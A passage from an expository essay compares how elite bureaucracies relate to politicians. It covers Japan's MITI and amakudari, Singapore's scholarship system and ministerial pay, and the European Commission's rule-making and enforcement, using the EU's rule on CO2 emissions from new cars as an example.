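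The ministry also placed many of its retiring officials in companies and public bodies linked to it, a practice called amakudari, or "descent from heaven". Amakudari and the ministry's guidance of industry probably supported each other. Having licences and loans to hand out made it easier for the ministry to place its officials, and a company with a former official on its board had someone who knew how seriously to take the ministry's requests.

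### What made a request effective

In the 1950s Japan was short of dollars, and the government rationed them. A firm that wanted to import coal, cotton or machinery had to apply to MITI for foreign exchange, and the sum allotted to each commodity effectively fixed how much of it the country could import. Steelmakers could not work without foreign raw materials, so a hint from MITI about the next allocation could be a serious threat. The American political scientist Chalmers Johnson (1982), in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, called the exchange law the most important instrument of control MITI ever had. Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, quote the passage to dispute it.

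MITI also had influence because firms needed official approval to buy foreign technology. The state-owned Japan Development Bank made cheap loans, and many observers thought the ministry's support also helped firms borrow from private banks. Firms that wanted to form cartels had their own reason to welcome guidance. Antitrust law made price-fixing a crime, but companies that cut production at a ministry's request hoped that prosecutors would leave them alone.

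Yoshiro Miwa, an economist at the University of Tokyo, and Mark Ramseyer, a law professor at Harvard, think these powers hardly changed what firms produced. In cotton spinning, MITI allocated foreign exchange by the number of spindles a firm had registered, so it had little room to reward obedience. Hundreds of tiny firms ran unregistered spindles on cotton they bought from others, and by 1961 they made nearly 15% of the industry's output. In the 1960s the Development Bank made over a third of its loans to ocean shipping. Yet Sanko Steamship, the fastest-growing shipping company, had refused government loans since the mid-1950s because of the controls that came with them.

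These examples show that firms could escape ministry control, but firms that complied quietly left less evidence. The cotton spinners needed a grey market only because rationing restricted them.

MITI's strongest power, its control over imports, was short-lived. According to Miwa and Ramseyer, the share of imports free of restrictions rose from 44% by volume in 1960 to 92% by 1963. MITI proposed a law that would have given it new powers over selected industries, but the Diet, Japan's parliament, let the bill die. From then on the ministry had to rely more on guidance, with fewer penalties to enforce it.

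### The Sumitomo Metals dispute of 1965

Demand for steel had fallen, and in July 1965 the six largest steelmakers agreed to hold their output for the next three months to 90% of its level the previous winter. They asked MITI to endorse the agreement, hoping that this would bind all six and protect them from prosecution. Sumitomo Metals, which had invested heavily in new plant and exported more than the others, wanted the quotas to exclude exports. It went along at first, but in November it announced that it would no longer cooperate. Coking coal was one of the few imports MITI still controlled, because the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) depended on votes from mining villages. On 19 November MITI's top official, Vice-Minister Sahashi Shigeru, threatened to limit Sumitomo's coking coal imports, and Sumitomo threatened to sue.

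Miwa and Ramseyer reviewed newspapers from 1965 and 1966 and concluded that Sumitomo had won its dispute with MITI. The legal scholar Frank Upham gave the standard version, in which Sumitomo lost, in an influential 1987 book. In his account, Sumitomo's president was visiting the other steelmakers by December to promise cooperation, and other businesses had learned what happened to a firm that defied MITI.

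Their argument begins with the coal. Sumitomo had two months' supply in stock and planned to produce about 10% more than its quota. For example, if it needed 100 shiploads a month for the quota and 110 for its own plan, and had 200 in stock, it could keep to its plan for twenty months with only the quota's coal from MITI, taking the other ten shiploads a month from stock. To stop it within six months, MITI would have had to withhold about a third of its coal. Even then, Sumitomo said, it would import pig iron, which needed no permission. MITI eventually allocated all the coal that the quota required.

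The January 1966 settlement was close to what Sumitomo had asked for. The company had exceeded its quota by 88,000 tons in the last quarter of 1965, but it had exported 55,000 of those tons, and the industry deducted only the other 33,000 from Sumitomo's next quota. In August, Sumitomo's president announced that the company would ignore any limits that continued into October, and MITI ended the limits within days.

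Miwa and Ramseyer go a little too far when they call the standard story simply false, since Sumitomo did accept a cut for its extra domestic sales. But their evidence shows that MITI was trying to make one firm keep to a cartel that the other five wanted, and had no separate plan for the steel industry to enforce. Such guidance works while nearly every firm gains from it. Sumitomo was also a poor choice for a public example, because it was a large exporter with two months' coal in stock. A smaller company with less coal and no money for lawyers might well have obeyed.

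Courts later limited such threats. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court held that MITI had acted illegally when it refused an export licence for equipment going to trade fairs in China. The equipment was on a list of goods that the United States wanted to keep from communist countries, but the court said the law allowed refusals only for direct economic reasons. In 1980 another Tokyo court convicted oil refiners of price-fixing, although MITI had helped to run their cartel, and the Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions in 1984. Companies could therefore no longer rely on a ministry's request to protect them from prosecution. A 1993 law on administrative procedure stated that guidance is voluntary and forbade officials to punish anyone for refusing to follow it.

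### From entry cohort to second career

Career officials joined a ministry straight from university, after an examination that only about 2.5% of candidates passed in the period Johnson studied. Most of those who passed came from the University of Tokyo, according to the extracts from his book in Yang's *Notes on Japanese Political Economy*. Officials who entered a ministry in the same year formed a cohort, which remained their most important tie even after they left government. In 1976 a former transport official, Oba Tetsuo, had to testify to the Diet about the Lockheed bribery scandal. The press reported that he shook with anger because the member questioning him had once been his junior at the ministry.

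Suppose 25 people enter MITI in the same spring. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical of the post-war decades. The recruits rise at about the same speed, and by their mid-forties nearly all of them run a section. Only six can become bureau chiefs, and those passed over begin to leave. When one of the six becomes vice-minister, the highest career post, all his remaining classmates resign so that nobody in the ministry is senior to him. They are then about 55, several years from a pension.

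According to the Tokyo Foundation, a Japanese think tank, the ministry had to find jobs for its retiring officials because large companies hired people for life, so a generalist in his fifties had little chance of finding a good job alone. It says that without a tacit promise of this help, known as amakudari, the most able officials would have left in their twenties or thirties, when companies wanted them most. Low pay made the promise more valuable. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) cites an estimate that officials' salaries in 1989 were 11% below the average national wage, although many officials came from the country's best universities.

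The ministry's personnel office therefore approached companies and public bodies to find each retiring official a suitable post. Some officials moved through several such posts and collected a retirement payment at each. The informal promise of a post for everyone in the cohort gave the ministry a strong hold over its members, because someone who embarrassed it at 45 could lose the job he was counting on at 55. For the first two years after retiring, an official needed permission from the National Personnel Authority to join a company that had dealt closely with his ministry, as *Ending "Amakudari" Descent from Heaven at Last?*, an article on Nippon.com, explains.

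### Did the officials or the ruling party govern?

Johnson thought MITI was essential to understanding Japan's growth after the war. His book describes a "developmental state", in which officials choose the industries a country should have and help them grow. In Japan, he wrote, "the politicians reign and the bureaucrats rule". Officials drafted nearly all laws, controlled the budget and originated most new policies. Any discussion outside the ministries took place in 246 advisory councils, whose members the ministers chose, and the Diet mostly ratified the results.

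Johnson saw some use in the politicians. In his account, the LDP protected officials from interest groups that might have distorted their plans, and made them give way to groups they could not ignore, such as farmers and small businesses. It also forced them to change course on pollution. Ministries also limited each other. The ministries for foreign affairs, finance and trade each had their own overseas network, and sometimes their own foreign policy. But Johnson wanted parliament and the courts to act mainly as a safety valve, which meant officials would usually work without supervision.

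*Japan's Political Marketplace* (Ramseyer and Rosenbluth 1993) offered the opposite explanation. It treated the LDP as a principal, which delegates tasks, and officials as the agents who carry them out. The party could veto whatever a ministry did and controlled promotion to the top. It also encouraged voters to bring it their complaints, so it heard about unpopular decisions without watching every office. Ambitious officials who knew this would propose what the party already wanted.

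Both theories predict that the LDP would seldom overrule or dismiss officials, so the rarity of vetoes and dismissals can't show which is right. Suppose agriculture officials draft a bill on rice prices and the LDP passes it unchanged. On Johnson's account, the politicians approved it because they left such matters to the ministry, while on Ramseyer and Rosenbluth's, the officials had worked out what rural LDP members would accept and drafted exactly that.

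This makes the second theory hard to refute. Hiwatari (1995), in an online discussion among Japan specialists, complained that the book drew the opposite conclusion from material that others had used to show bureaucratic dominance, without adding new information. Rosenbluth (1995) replied in the same forum with *P-A Theory and Bureaucratic Dominance*, which accepted that the two theories often predict the same behaviour. She suggested that the best test would come when other parties took power, because officials would then either carry out the new policies or obstruct them.

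The LDP had first lost power in 1993, to a coalition that lasted less than a year. David Arase, in a 1994 review quoted in Wikisum's *Ramseyer and Rosenbluth*, argued that officials showed their independence by resisting administrative reform and pressing the new parties to accept tight budgets and a higher consumption tax. But when Prime Minister Hosokawa Morihiro announced a 7% tax in February 1994, his coalition partners made him withdraw it within days. Officials also had good reason to expect the LDP to return to power, so they may still have been considering its wishes.

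The Democratic Party of Japan's time in government, from 2009 to 2012, was a longer test. The party had promised to take control of policy away from officials, and it abolished the regular meeting at which vice-ministers settled business before cabinet. In 2012 it passed the increase in consumption tax that the finance ministry had wanted for years. The LDP voted for the increase too, so it was not clearly a victory for the officials.

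Evidence from inside the ministries suggests that both theories are partly right, with the balance shifting over time. In *Japan's Administrative Elite*, Koh cites Muramatsu Michio's surveys and Yung Park's interviews with nearly two hundred politicians, officials and others, which found that LDP politicians were gaining influence by the 1980s. Koh still considered Johnson's account of MITI's earlier role convincing. In surveys from 1976–77 and 2001–02, officials whose views were closest to the LDP's tended to see their own room for action as wider, so an official may feel independent mainly because the party already agrees with him.

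### Which industries, banks and builders benefited

In *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)*, Beason and Weinstein (1993; journal version 1996) compared the cheap loans, subsidies, tariff protection and tax relief that thirteen industries received over 35 years. A disproportionate share of the support went to slow-growing industries and to those where larger production brought no savings. Mining, for example, received far more help than its growth could justify. If MITI had been choosing the industries of the future, fast-growing industries should have received the most help. Beason and Weinstein also found no evidence that the support raised productivity.

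This fits a ruling party looking after its voters better than a ministry planning for growth. It weakens Johnson's argument less than it seems to, because he emphasized foreign exchange and informal guidance, which are hard to measure. Slow growth may also have prompted the support, if officials helped some industries because they were declining. But anyone who credits MITI with Japan's rise still has to explain why the measurable support shows no benefit.

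The finance ministry's placements in banks may have done harm. In *Did Amakudari Undermine the Effectiveness of Regulator Monitoring in Japan?*, Horiuchi and Shimizu (1998, published 2001) described an unspoken bargain in which the ministry supervised a bank less strictly as long as it kept hiring retired officials. A bank that stopped could expect a harder inspection. To test this, they compared regional banks that had hired retired officials with those that had not, covering more than 120 banks and about 200 officials from 1977 to 1992. The results supported their model, and they concluded that these relationships made bank management less prudent.

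The comparison can't fully separate cause from effect. *Monitoring the Monitors* found that retired officials from the finance ministry and the Bank of Japan tended to join banks that were already unprofitable. The authorities may have sent them there to repair the damage. In that case, weak banks would have more former officials even if nobody had relaxed supervision.

*Regulatory capture in public procurement* (Asai, Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2021) links the career moves of public officials to the contracts their new employers win. It compares the same firm before and after it hired a former official, so the firm's lasting strengths cannot explain the result. An earlier version of the study estimated that a construction firm's chance of winning a contract rose by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, or 6.6 to 10.8%, after such a hire, so a firm that used to win about 11 of every 100 contracts would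 win about 12.

Asai and colleagues think that successive generations of officials and firms kept up the exchange, with firms hiring officials as they retired and receiving contracts from those who would retire later. The pattern of awards did not look like separate deals between one official and one firm. This is a serious problem for any system that examines one departure at a time, as France's HATVP does, because the official who joins a company may never have handled its files, and the company may have been favoured by a different official who never works there.

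Incerti examined the first job after government of every former official in a decade of Japanese government records. Private firms mainly wanted senior officials from the finance and trade ministries. Firms that hired them then received more government loans than similar firms that had not, and their share prices tended to rise when the appointments became known. About half of all former officials, more often those of lower rank, went to public corporations or nonprofits. Nonprofits with former officials in leading positions received larger government contracts, and their contract figures showed irregularities absent at similar nonprofits without such ties.

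Firms were unlikely to pay for jobs for the second group, so Incerti argues that ministries directed public money to bodies that could employ them. A ministry can't tell a 23-year-old recruit whether he will become a bureau chief or leave as a section head, so it has to promise all recruits a later job, and taxpayers fund the jobs that companies won't. In interviews, people from business, government and nonprofits valued former officials' connections but often doubted their technical or managerial ability.

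### How the ministries lost power

The finance ministry was the first to lose a large part of its authority. Share and land prices collapsed after 1990, leaving banks with property loans that borrowers could not repay. The ministry, which supervised the banks, hoped for years that prices would recover. In 1996 the government spent 685 billion yen to close failed housing-loan companies, several of them run by former ministry officials. A large bank and one of the four biggest brokers collapsed in November 1997. Two months later, prosecutors arrested ministry inspectors who had accepted lavish entertainment from the banks they inspected.

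In 1998 the government moved bank supervision from the finance ministry to a new agency, and a revised law gave the Bank of Japan more independence. In 2001 the ministry also lost its traditional Japanese name, though it kept control of budgets and taxes. Politicians could break up even the most prestigious ministry, as Ramseyer and Rosenbluth would expect. But they did so only after a banking collapse and arrests, which suggests that they had not been supervising it closely.

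A law passed in 2007 forbids serving officials from asking companies to hire their colleagues or giving companies information about them for that purpose. It also restricts officials from seeking work with businesses they deal with in office. A central job office was to take over placement from the ministries, and a new commission was to investigate violations. The rules took effect at the end of 2008, but political disputes left the commission without members until 2012.

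The education ministry got around the ban by passing names and vacancies through a retired personnel official, since the law was aimed mainly at people still in office. In January 2017 the commission reported that the ministry had helped a former head of its higher education bureau get a post at Waseda University, which depended on the ministry for subsidies and approvals. Vice-Minister Maekawa Kihei resigned, and the ministry's own inquiry found about sixty violations. The scheme had been running for years before the commission exposed it.

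Ministers had meanwhile taken more control of promotion. Before 2014 each ministry normally drew up its own list for the senior posts, and the minister approved it. In May 2014 Abe Shinzo's government set up the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs, which made the prime minister's office responsible for vetting candidates for about 600 posts. Ramseyer and Rosenbluth had said the party already had this control over careers, and the bureau made it formal and visible.

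Political control of promotions also made officials more likely to break rules to please politicians. In 2018 the finance ministry admitted that officials had altered records about the cheap sale of public land to a school operator with links to Prime Minister Abe's wife. Nobody has shown that Abe asked them to do it. Critics blamed officials' eagerness to please the people who now decided their promotions. If they were right, no politician needed to give an order, so the files would not contain one.

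Amakudari continues in a more public form. Former managers must report most new jobs they take within two years of leaving, and the government's yearly lists contain well over a thousand such jobs. The lists show where people went, but not how many of the moves ministries still arrange.

Far fewer people now apply for the elite posts. About 12,000 people applied for the main spring examination for career-track posts in 2025, compared with about 45,000 for its predecessor in the mid-1990s. In 2024 the University of Tokyo supplied only about one in ten of the successful candidates. Long hours, slow promotion and a less certain second career are plausible reasons for the decline in applications. Some applicants now take a separate autumn examination, and Japan has over a third fewer people in their early twenties than in 1995, but the number of applicants has fallen by much more than that.

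## How Singapore moves scholarship holders into government

Singapore's government picks many of its future senior officials at about 18, earlier than Japan's ministries, which recruit graduates. It pays for their degrees and requires them to work for the government afterwards. The most successful run ministries and state-linked companies, and some join the ruling People's Action Party (PAP) and enter the cabinet.

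### From school to the Administrative Service

The Public Service Commission awards the most prestigious scholarships. Its members are company directors, academics and other people from outside the civil service, whom the president appoints on the prime minister's advice. Its chairman, Lee (2026), said in *Opening Address by Mr Lee Tzu Yang at the 2026 PSC Scholarships* that the colonial government created it in 1951 to prevent patronage and to replace British officials with local ones more quickly.

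Unlike a French jury, which ranks candidates by their marks, the Public Service Commission makes an overall judgement. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it considers academic results, school reports, a personal statement and activities outside class, and looks for qualities such as leadership potential and resilience. This can reveal people whom written exams would miss, but it leaves more room for bias than anonymous exams do, because a confident pupil from a school that has produced many scholarship holders is likely to know what the panel hopes to hear.

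The commission awarded 61 scholarships in 2025: 22 for general administration, 29 for professions such as engineering, law and teaching, nine for the armed forces and police, and one for a master's degree. Fifty-three recipients went abroad, 48 of them to Britain or the United States. In 2026 it chose 74 people from 15 schools, the largest group since 2019. They make up only about one in 500 people their age, although other public agencies also award scholarships.

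In return, scholars accept a bond. Those who study in English-speaking countries normally owe the government six years of work, and those who stay in Singapore owe four. Anyone who leaves early must repay the cost of the scholarship with interest. A scholar who graduates at 22 with a six-year bond is 28 before she can leave without repaying, and by then she has usually held several posts and her superiors have formed a view of how far she will rise.

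They record that view as a yearly estimate. In the 1980s the civil service adopted a method from the oil company Shell, which called the result "currently estimated potential". Supervisors estimate the most senior job an officer could eventually do well, and panels compare these estimates across officers. One quality they look for is "helicopter" vision, the ability to see a problem in its wider setting and still deal with the details. The estimate is separate from the officer's performance appraisal, so someone can do her present job very well and still have a low estimate.

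Such estimates can come true partly because managers act on them. Suppose two officers are equally able, but a panel rates only one of them as a future permanent secretary, the top official in a ministry. She gets the posts close to ministers, where she learns more and gets noticed by more people. Her success ten years later seems to confirm the estimate, although the other officer might have done equally well in the same posts.

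Being selected at 18 does not lead straight to the top career track. The minister in charge of the public service told parliament that the Administrative Service has not taken new graduates directly since 2003 (Chan, 2023). Officers generally work elsewhere in the public service for at least a few years before the commission considers them. At the end of 2022, about nine in ten Administrative Officers had entered this way, up from three in four a decade earlier. In 2025 the commission found 17 candidates suitable.

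This later decision gives people without a scholarship a second chance, but few have benefited. About 11% of Administrative Officers at the end of 2022 had not held a government scholarship, up from about 7% ten years earlier. Recruitment may have changed faster than these figures suggest, because officers stay for many years. But if half of them left during the decade, and those who left were typical, only about 15% of the newcomers had not held one.

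### What generals do next

The armed forces also award scholarships, and their generals retire at an average age of about 46. In *Continuation of Public Service by Other Means*, Ng (2021) traced the 170 people who held a general's or admiral's rank between 1965 and 2018, of whom 147 had retired by May 2020. Of the 143 first jobs after retirement that he recorded, 82 (57%) were in public bodies, 40 (28%) in state-linked companies and similar organisations, 14 (10%) in the private sector and six (4%) in politics. Ng gives the combined share of public, state-linked and political jobs as around 80%, but his counts add up to 90%.

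Some of these retired officers stayed in defence. Of the jobs in public bodies, 23 were at the defence ministry, and of those in state-linked firms, 17 were at the defence company ST Engineering.

Ng interviewed three retired generals about how officers move into government. Some officers belong to the Administrative Service while they are still in uniform, and the government plans their civilian careers from the start. One interviewee described their military service as a secondment. Military personnel grew from 10% of the Administrative Service in 1995 to 17.8% by 2007.

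Other generals have no guaranteed job and rely on word of mouth. One received an unexpected offer, probably because another organisation's permanent secretary, while chatting with his superior, had asked whether anyone was leaving the military. Ng considered such hiring fair because the vacancies were real and both sides were satisfied. But he interviewed only people who had found good jobs, and outsiders can't compete for a vacancy they never hear about.

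Worthington (1999), in *An Asian Core Executive*, applied the Japanese term amakudari to some appointments in Singapore's public sector. The term only partly fits generals, because Japanese ministries placed officials near the end of their careers, while a Singaporean general may have twenty working years left.

### From the civil service into the cabinet

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong followed the whole path. He studied in the United States on a government scholarship, worked in the finance ministry and for then Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong, and became chief executive of the Energy Market Authority. Lee asked him to enter politics in 2011, and Wong succeeded Lee in 2024.

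Prime Minister Lawrence Wong now recruits in the same way. In *PM Lawrence Wong on Government's Response to "2026 Review of Salaries"* (Wong, 2026), he told parliament that he had approached several senior permanent secretaries before the 2025 election because they could have taken on major ministries quickly. None agreed, but he did persuade Jeffrey Siow and Jasmin Lau, who were senior civil servants, and David Neo, the chief of army. All three were younger than the permanent secretaries and left their posts only weeks before the election.

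At least six of the roughly 18 members of the cabinet that Wong formed in May 2025 had held government scholarships: Wong himself, Lee Hsien Loong, Chan Chun Sing, Ong Ye Kung, Vivian Balakrishnan and Chee Hong Tat. The true share is probably closer to half. The cabinet also contains lawyers, a doctor who ran a private healthcare company, and others who never belonged to the Administrative Service.

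### How the government sets ministers' pay

The government argues that high salaries help it recruit able people and discourage corruption. An entry-level minister's reference salary is 60% of the median income of the 1,000 highest-earning citizens. This median would not change if the highest income doubled. In *Ministerial Statement by Coordinating Minister for Public Services, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, Chan (2026) put the latest median slightly above S$3 million. The reference salary consists of 13 months of fixed pay and seven months of variable pay.

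| Step | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the top 1,000 incomes | S$1.83 million | S$3 million |
| After the 40% discount | S$1.1 million | S$1.8 million |
| One month's pay (a twentieth) | S$55,000 | S$90,000 |
| Fixed pay (13 months) | S$715,000 | S$1.17 million |
| Variable pay (7 months) | S$385,000 | S$630,000 |

The old median is calculated from the salary, and all figures are rounded. Part of the variable pay depends on economic growth, unemployment, and real income growth among middle- and low-income citizens. Another part depends on individual performance, which the prime minister judges. He also sets each minister's grade and place in the salary range.

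Actual pay can exceed the reference salary. Speaking for the opposition Workers' Party, Singh (2026) pointed out in *Speech by Pritam Singh On Debate on Ministerial Statement (Salary Review)* that ministers' variable pay averaged 9.7 months between 2013 and 2017. With that average, a minister on S$55,000 a month receives 22.7 months' pay a year, or about S$1.25 million, rather than the reference S$1.1 million. Ministers also receive an MP's allowance. Singh said that when another opposition member asked for the figures from 2018 to 2024, the government gave a range for only one of the three variable components.

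The benchmark for ministerial salaries had not changed for 15 years when the government appointed a committee to review it in December 2025. The Business Times' *Singapore convenes committee to review ministerial salaries* (2026) lists the members. The chairman also chaired Singapore LNG Corporation, a state-owned gas company, and two members, Lily Kong and Ramlee Buang, sat on the Public Service Commission. The committee was formally independent, but some members held posts in the system whose leaders' pay they were reviewing.

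On 8 September 2026 the government accepted the new benchmark but decided not to apply it to serving ministers immediately. Their pay will rise by up to 9% from 15 October, taking an entry-level salary to about S$1.2 million. Wong expects most ministers at this grade to earn about S$1.35 million by the end of the parliamentary term. His own salary rises immediately from S$2.2 million to S$3.6 million, or US$2.85 million according to *Singapore PM's annual salary to rise 64% to $2.85 million* (Kok and Yong, 2026). He has promised to donate the increase for five years, which is about S$1.4 million a year according to *Changes to salaries of political appointment holders and MPs explained* (Chin, 2026).

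One objection is that the formula lets ministers gain when top incomes grow faster than everyone else's. But since 2011, by Chan's figures, the benchmark has grown by about 3.6% a year, more slowly than median wages (4.3%) or wages at the 20th percentile (4.6%). The Workers' Party would still prefer to set ministers' pay as a multiple of an MP's allowance and tie that allowance to a public servant's salary, which voters would find easier to relate to.

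The evidence that higher pay brings in better ministers is weak. Wong approached some business leaders who earned several times a minister's salary, and all of them declined, but none told him that pay was the reason. Singh noted that most ministers still come from the public sector, where some earned less than they do in the cabinet. The government's strongest point is that some senior permanent secretaries now earn more than ministers, so joining the cabinet could mean a pay cut as well as the risk of losing an election.

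### A family network or a meritocracy

In *The Ruling Elite of Singapore* (2014), the historian Michael Barr argued that this system is a network around one family and its party, and he called the country "a Chinese family business". In his account, PAP leaders created an English-educated elite between the 1950s and the 1970s. During the 1980s Lee Kuan Yew, the first prime minister, gained enough power to decide alone what kind of people to recruit. The system then increasingly favoured ethnic Chinese, pupils of elite schools and men with military scholarships. Barr presented Lee Hsien Loong, Lee Kuan Yew's son and a former brigadier-general, as the model product of this system.

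Rocamora (2014), in a review of *The Ruling Elite of Singapore*, thought this conclusion went too far. He argued that a true dynasty would promote relatives regardless of ability, while Singapore requires even the Lees to be educated and competent. He also found it unsurprising that leaders know each other in such a small country, or that most are Chinese when three quarters of the population is. Lee Kuan Yew did not always get his way, since his colleagues ended his programmes to encourage educated women to have more children and poorer women to have fewer.

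In another review of *The Ruling Elite of Singapore*, Loh credited Barr with sustained research into a closed subject but found his interviews too few to map a network of power. Loh also complained that the book hardly examined whether recruiting more Chinese and military leaders had changed government policy.

Later events support Barr's claims about the party more than his claims about the family. Lee Hsien Loong handed over to Wong, who is not a relative, though Lee stayed in the cabinet as senior minister. His younger brother, Lee Hsien Yang, had been a government scholar, a brigadier-general and head of the state-linked company Singtel. This record did not get him back into government after he publicly fell out with his brother, then prime minister, and joined an opposition party. Family connections and a perfect record were apparently not enough without the support of the ruling party's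 leaders.

The government defends the system by pointing to its results. Singapore had the third-lowest perceived corruption of 180 countries in Transparency International's 2024 index. Rocamora mentions decades of growth and says more than 80% of the population lives in government housing. The commission also publishes its selection criteria and the number of awards in each field.

These results show that Singapore's officials have governed well, but not that choosing them at 18 was the reason. Worthington observed that the country inherited a successful economy and an efficient administration from the colonial period. Hong Kong also grew rich with a small administrative elite, recruited mainly from people who already had degrees. The published criteria help candidates prepare, but don't show how the panel weighs each criterion or whether equally able pupils from different families have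 the same chance. All three winners of the President's Scholarship in 2025, the most prestigious award, came from Raffles Institution and Hwa Chong Institution, two of the best-known elite schools. Three people are too few to prove bias. The commission could provide much better evidence by publishing applicants' schools and family incomes alongside its decisions.

### Who can remove or punish them

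The Public Service Commission can dismiss civil servants. In 2025 it completed 37 cases under its rules for serious misconduct, and 18 ended in dismissal, one of them for corruption. The chairman says the commission treats officers with the same rigour whatever their seniority, but its table of cases, which lists the offence and penalty, omits the officer's rank.

Voters can remove individual ministers, but they have never voted the PAP out of power. In May 2025 the party won 65.6% of the vote and 87 of the 97 elected seats. Even its lowest share since independence, 60.1% in 2011, gave it 81 of 87 seats. In that election, voters in one constituency rejected a team that included the foreign minister, George Yeo, a former scholarship holder and brigadier-general. The PAP responds to lost votes even when its majority is safe, and its government cut ministers' pay by about a third soon after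 the 2011 election.

Voters depend on others to tell them what officials do, and the government has considerable power over the news. Newspapers need a yearly permit, and the law gives government-approved shareholders special voting rights. In 2021 a former minister and permanent secretary, Khaw Boon Wan, became chairman of the company that publishes most of the daily papers. A 2019 law lets ministers order websites to attach corrections to statements the ministers consider false, and the author can go to court only afterwards. PAP leaders have also won large defamation awards against opposition politicians. Opposition members can question ministers in parliament, as Singh did about bonuses, but can't make them answer fully.

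The Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau has more power to obtain facts. It investigates ministers as well as officials, but it reports to the prime minister. If he refuses to allow an inquiry, the constitution lets the bureau go ahead with the president's consent.

The bureau arrested the transport minister, S. Iswaran, in July 2023 after it found evidence of a free flight while investigating something else. He had accepted about S$400,000 in gifts, including tickets to musicals and football matches, from two businessmen. Prosecutors replaced the two corruption charges with the lesser offence of accepting valuable gifts from people he dealt with officially. In October 2024 the judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison, more than the prosecutors had asked for. He was the first former minister to go to prison in almost fifty years.

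The Iswaran case meets all of Bovens's test of accountability, since investigators obtained the facts, Iswaran had to answer for them and a court punished him. It also weakens the argument that high pay prevents misconduct, because Iswaran earned about S$1 million a year. But Lee Hsien Loong had agreed to the investigation, and neither the press nor parliament had exposed the gifts, some of them several years old. The system can punish a minister when the prime minister consents, but nobody knows how well it would work if he objected.

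The bureau has been less successful with state-linked business. Keppel Offshore & Marine agreed in 2017 to pay US$422 million in penalties over bribes in Brazil. In 2023 the bureau gave only stern warnings to six former Keppel managers, because it did not think the evidence would support a prosecution.

### Why the party and the officials need each other

An ambitious official's only realistic route into the cabinet is through the People's Action Party, which has governed since 1959. The electoral system makes that route safer because most constituencies elect party teams of four or five candidates, so a newcomer can run alongside an established minister. Goh Chok Tong, prime minister from 1990 to 2004, said in 2006 that many successful young people might not risk their careers without a good chance of winning their first election. The government also strongly influences appointments to senior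 posts in ministries and state-linked companies, so officials have reason to keep its goodwill even if they never enter politics.

The PAP needs the officials because it recruits most of its ministers from the public sector. Wong said his years in the finance ministry made it easier to take charge there. The party also bases its claim to rule on competent government, which it can't deliver without these officials.

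Officials now seem to have a stronger bargaining position than the prime minister when he asks them to join the cabinet. A permanent secretary who refuses keeps a well-paid, influential job, while the prime minister has to find someone else to run a ministry. Wong says recruiting from the public service is becoming harder, and three of his most senior ministers will be 70 or older by the next term.

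A few former officials have joined the opposition instead. Tan Jee Say, Goh's former principal private secretary, stood for an opposition party in 2011 and lost. If people like him began to win seats, voters could choose an alternative government with administrative experience, and officials who wanted to become ministers would no longer have to join the PAP.

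## How the European Commission governs at a distance from elections

Unlike Singapore's officials, who answer to one party, the European Commission answers to no single party or government. Voters also can't replace its leaders at a European election as directly as they can replace a national government.

The Commission also has little money and few staff. The EU budget is about 1% of its members' combined national income, while public spending in a typical member state is nearly half of national income. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik estimated in *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (2002) that the EU's workforce was about one-fortieth the size of the comparable civilian staff of the US federal government.

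The Commission's power comes mainly from rules that other people pay to follow. A ministry that subsidizes cleaner factories has to find the money in its own budget. If the EU limits emissions instead, factory owners pay for the filters and national inspectors check them. In *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default* (2014), the Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that this leads to too many rules in too much detail, because regulators treat compliance as free.

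The Commission alone can propose most EU laws. Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, can ask for a proposal but can't write one themselves. For most of the negotiation, governments can accept the Commission's text by qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27, with 65% of the population), but they must be unanimous to change it against the Commission's wishes. *The policy priorities of the von der Leyen II Commission* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) counts over 400 initiatives the Commission has announced since December 2024, almost half of them on prosperity and competitiveness. Many such proposals begin as requests from national leaders, so the Commission controls their wording and timing more than the broad agenda.

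The European Commission decides competition cases without a vote by ministers or Parliament. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and it has gained similar powers over AI companies. In 2019 it blocked a merger of the rail businesses of Siemens and Alstom, although the French and German governments had both campaigned for it. The Commission can also take a government to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law. In 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for failing to comply with an earlier judgment on asylum.

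### One rule for cars, from draft to fine

The EU regulation on carbon dioxide from new cars shows where elected politicians can intervene. In 2021 the Commission proposed an amendment that would require average emissions from new cars to fall to zero by 2035.

| Stage | What happened | Could elected politicians stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, July 2021 | The commissioners approved the draft | Only by persuading commissioners |
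| Parliament, February 2023 | Members approved the agreed text by 340 votes to 279 | Yes, by a majority vote |
| Council, March 2023 | Ministers approved it after a delay of several weeks | Yes, if at least four states with over 35% of the population refused |
| Detailed rules | The Commission drafts them | Sometimes, but they must organise a majority against |
| Enforcement | The Commission calculates what each manufacturer owes | No, unless they change the law |

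The Council vote was nearly a formality until Germany withdrew its support at the last moment. Italy, Poland and Bulgaria also objected, and the four countries together had a large enough share of the EU's population to block the law. Germany gave way after the Commission promised to find a way to register cars that run only on carbon-neutral fuel. Germany had won a concession, but the Commission would still draft the rules to carry it out.

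The Commission makes detailed rules mainly through implementing acts and delegated acts. For implementing acts, it consults a committee of national officials, a system known as comitology. A qualified majority of the committee can block a draft, but if the officials are divided, the Commission can often go ahead. For delegated acts, which fill in or adjust a law, Parliament or the Council usually has at least two months to object. An objection in Parliament needs a majority of all its members, so absent members in effect help the Commission. HowTheyVote.eu's *Roll-Call Votes in the European Parliament* (2026) records that on 20 October 2026 Parliament rejected, by 407 votes to 199, a resolution on a Commission regulation about certifying carbon storage on farms. The resolution was almost certainly an objection.

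A manufacturer pays €95 for each gram of CO2 per kilometre above its target, multiplied by the number of cars it registers. If it registers 500,000 cars and misses its target by two grams, it owes €95 million. In 2025 manufacturers warned that they faced enormous penalties, and Parliament and the Council let them average their emissions over three years. Parliament and the Council could make this change because the Commission had agreed to propose it. That December the Commission also proposed weakening the 2035 target from a 100% cut to 90%.

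### Majone's case for unelected regulators

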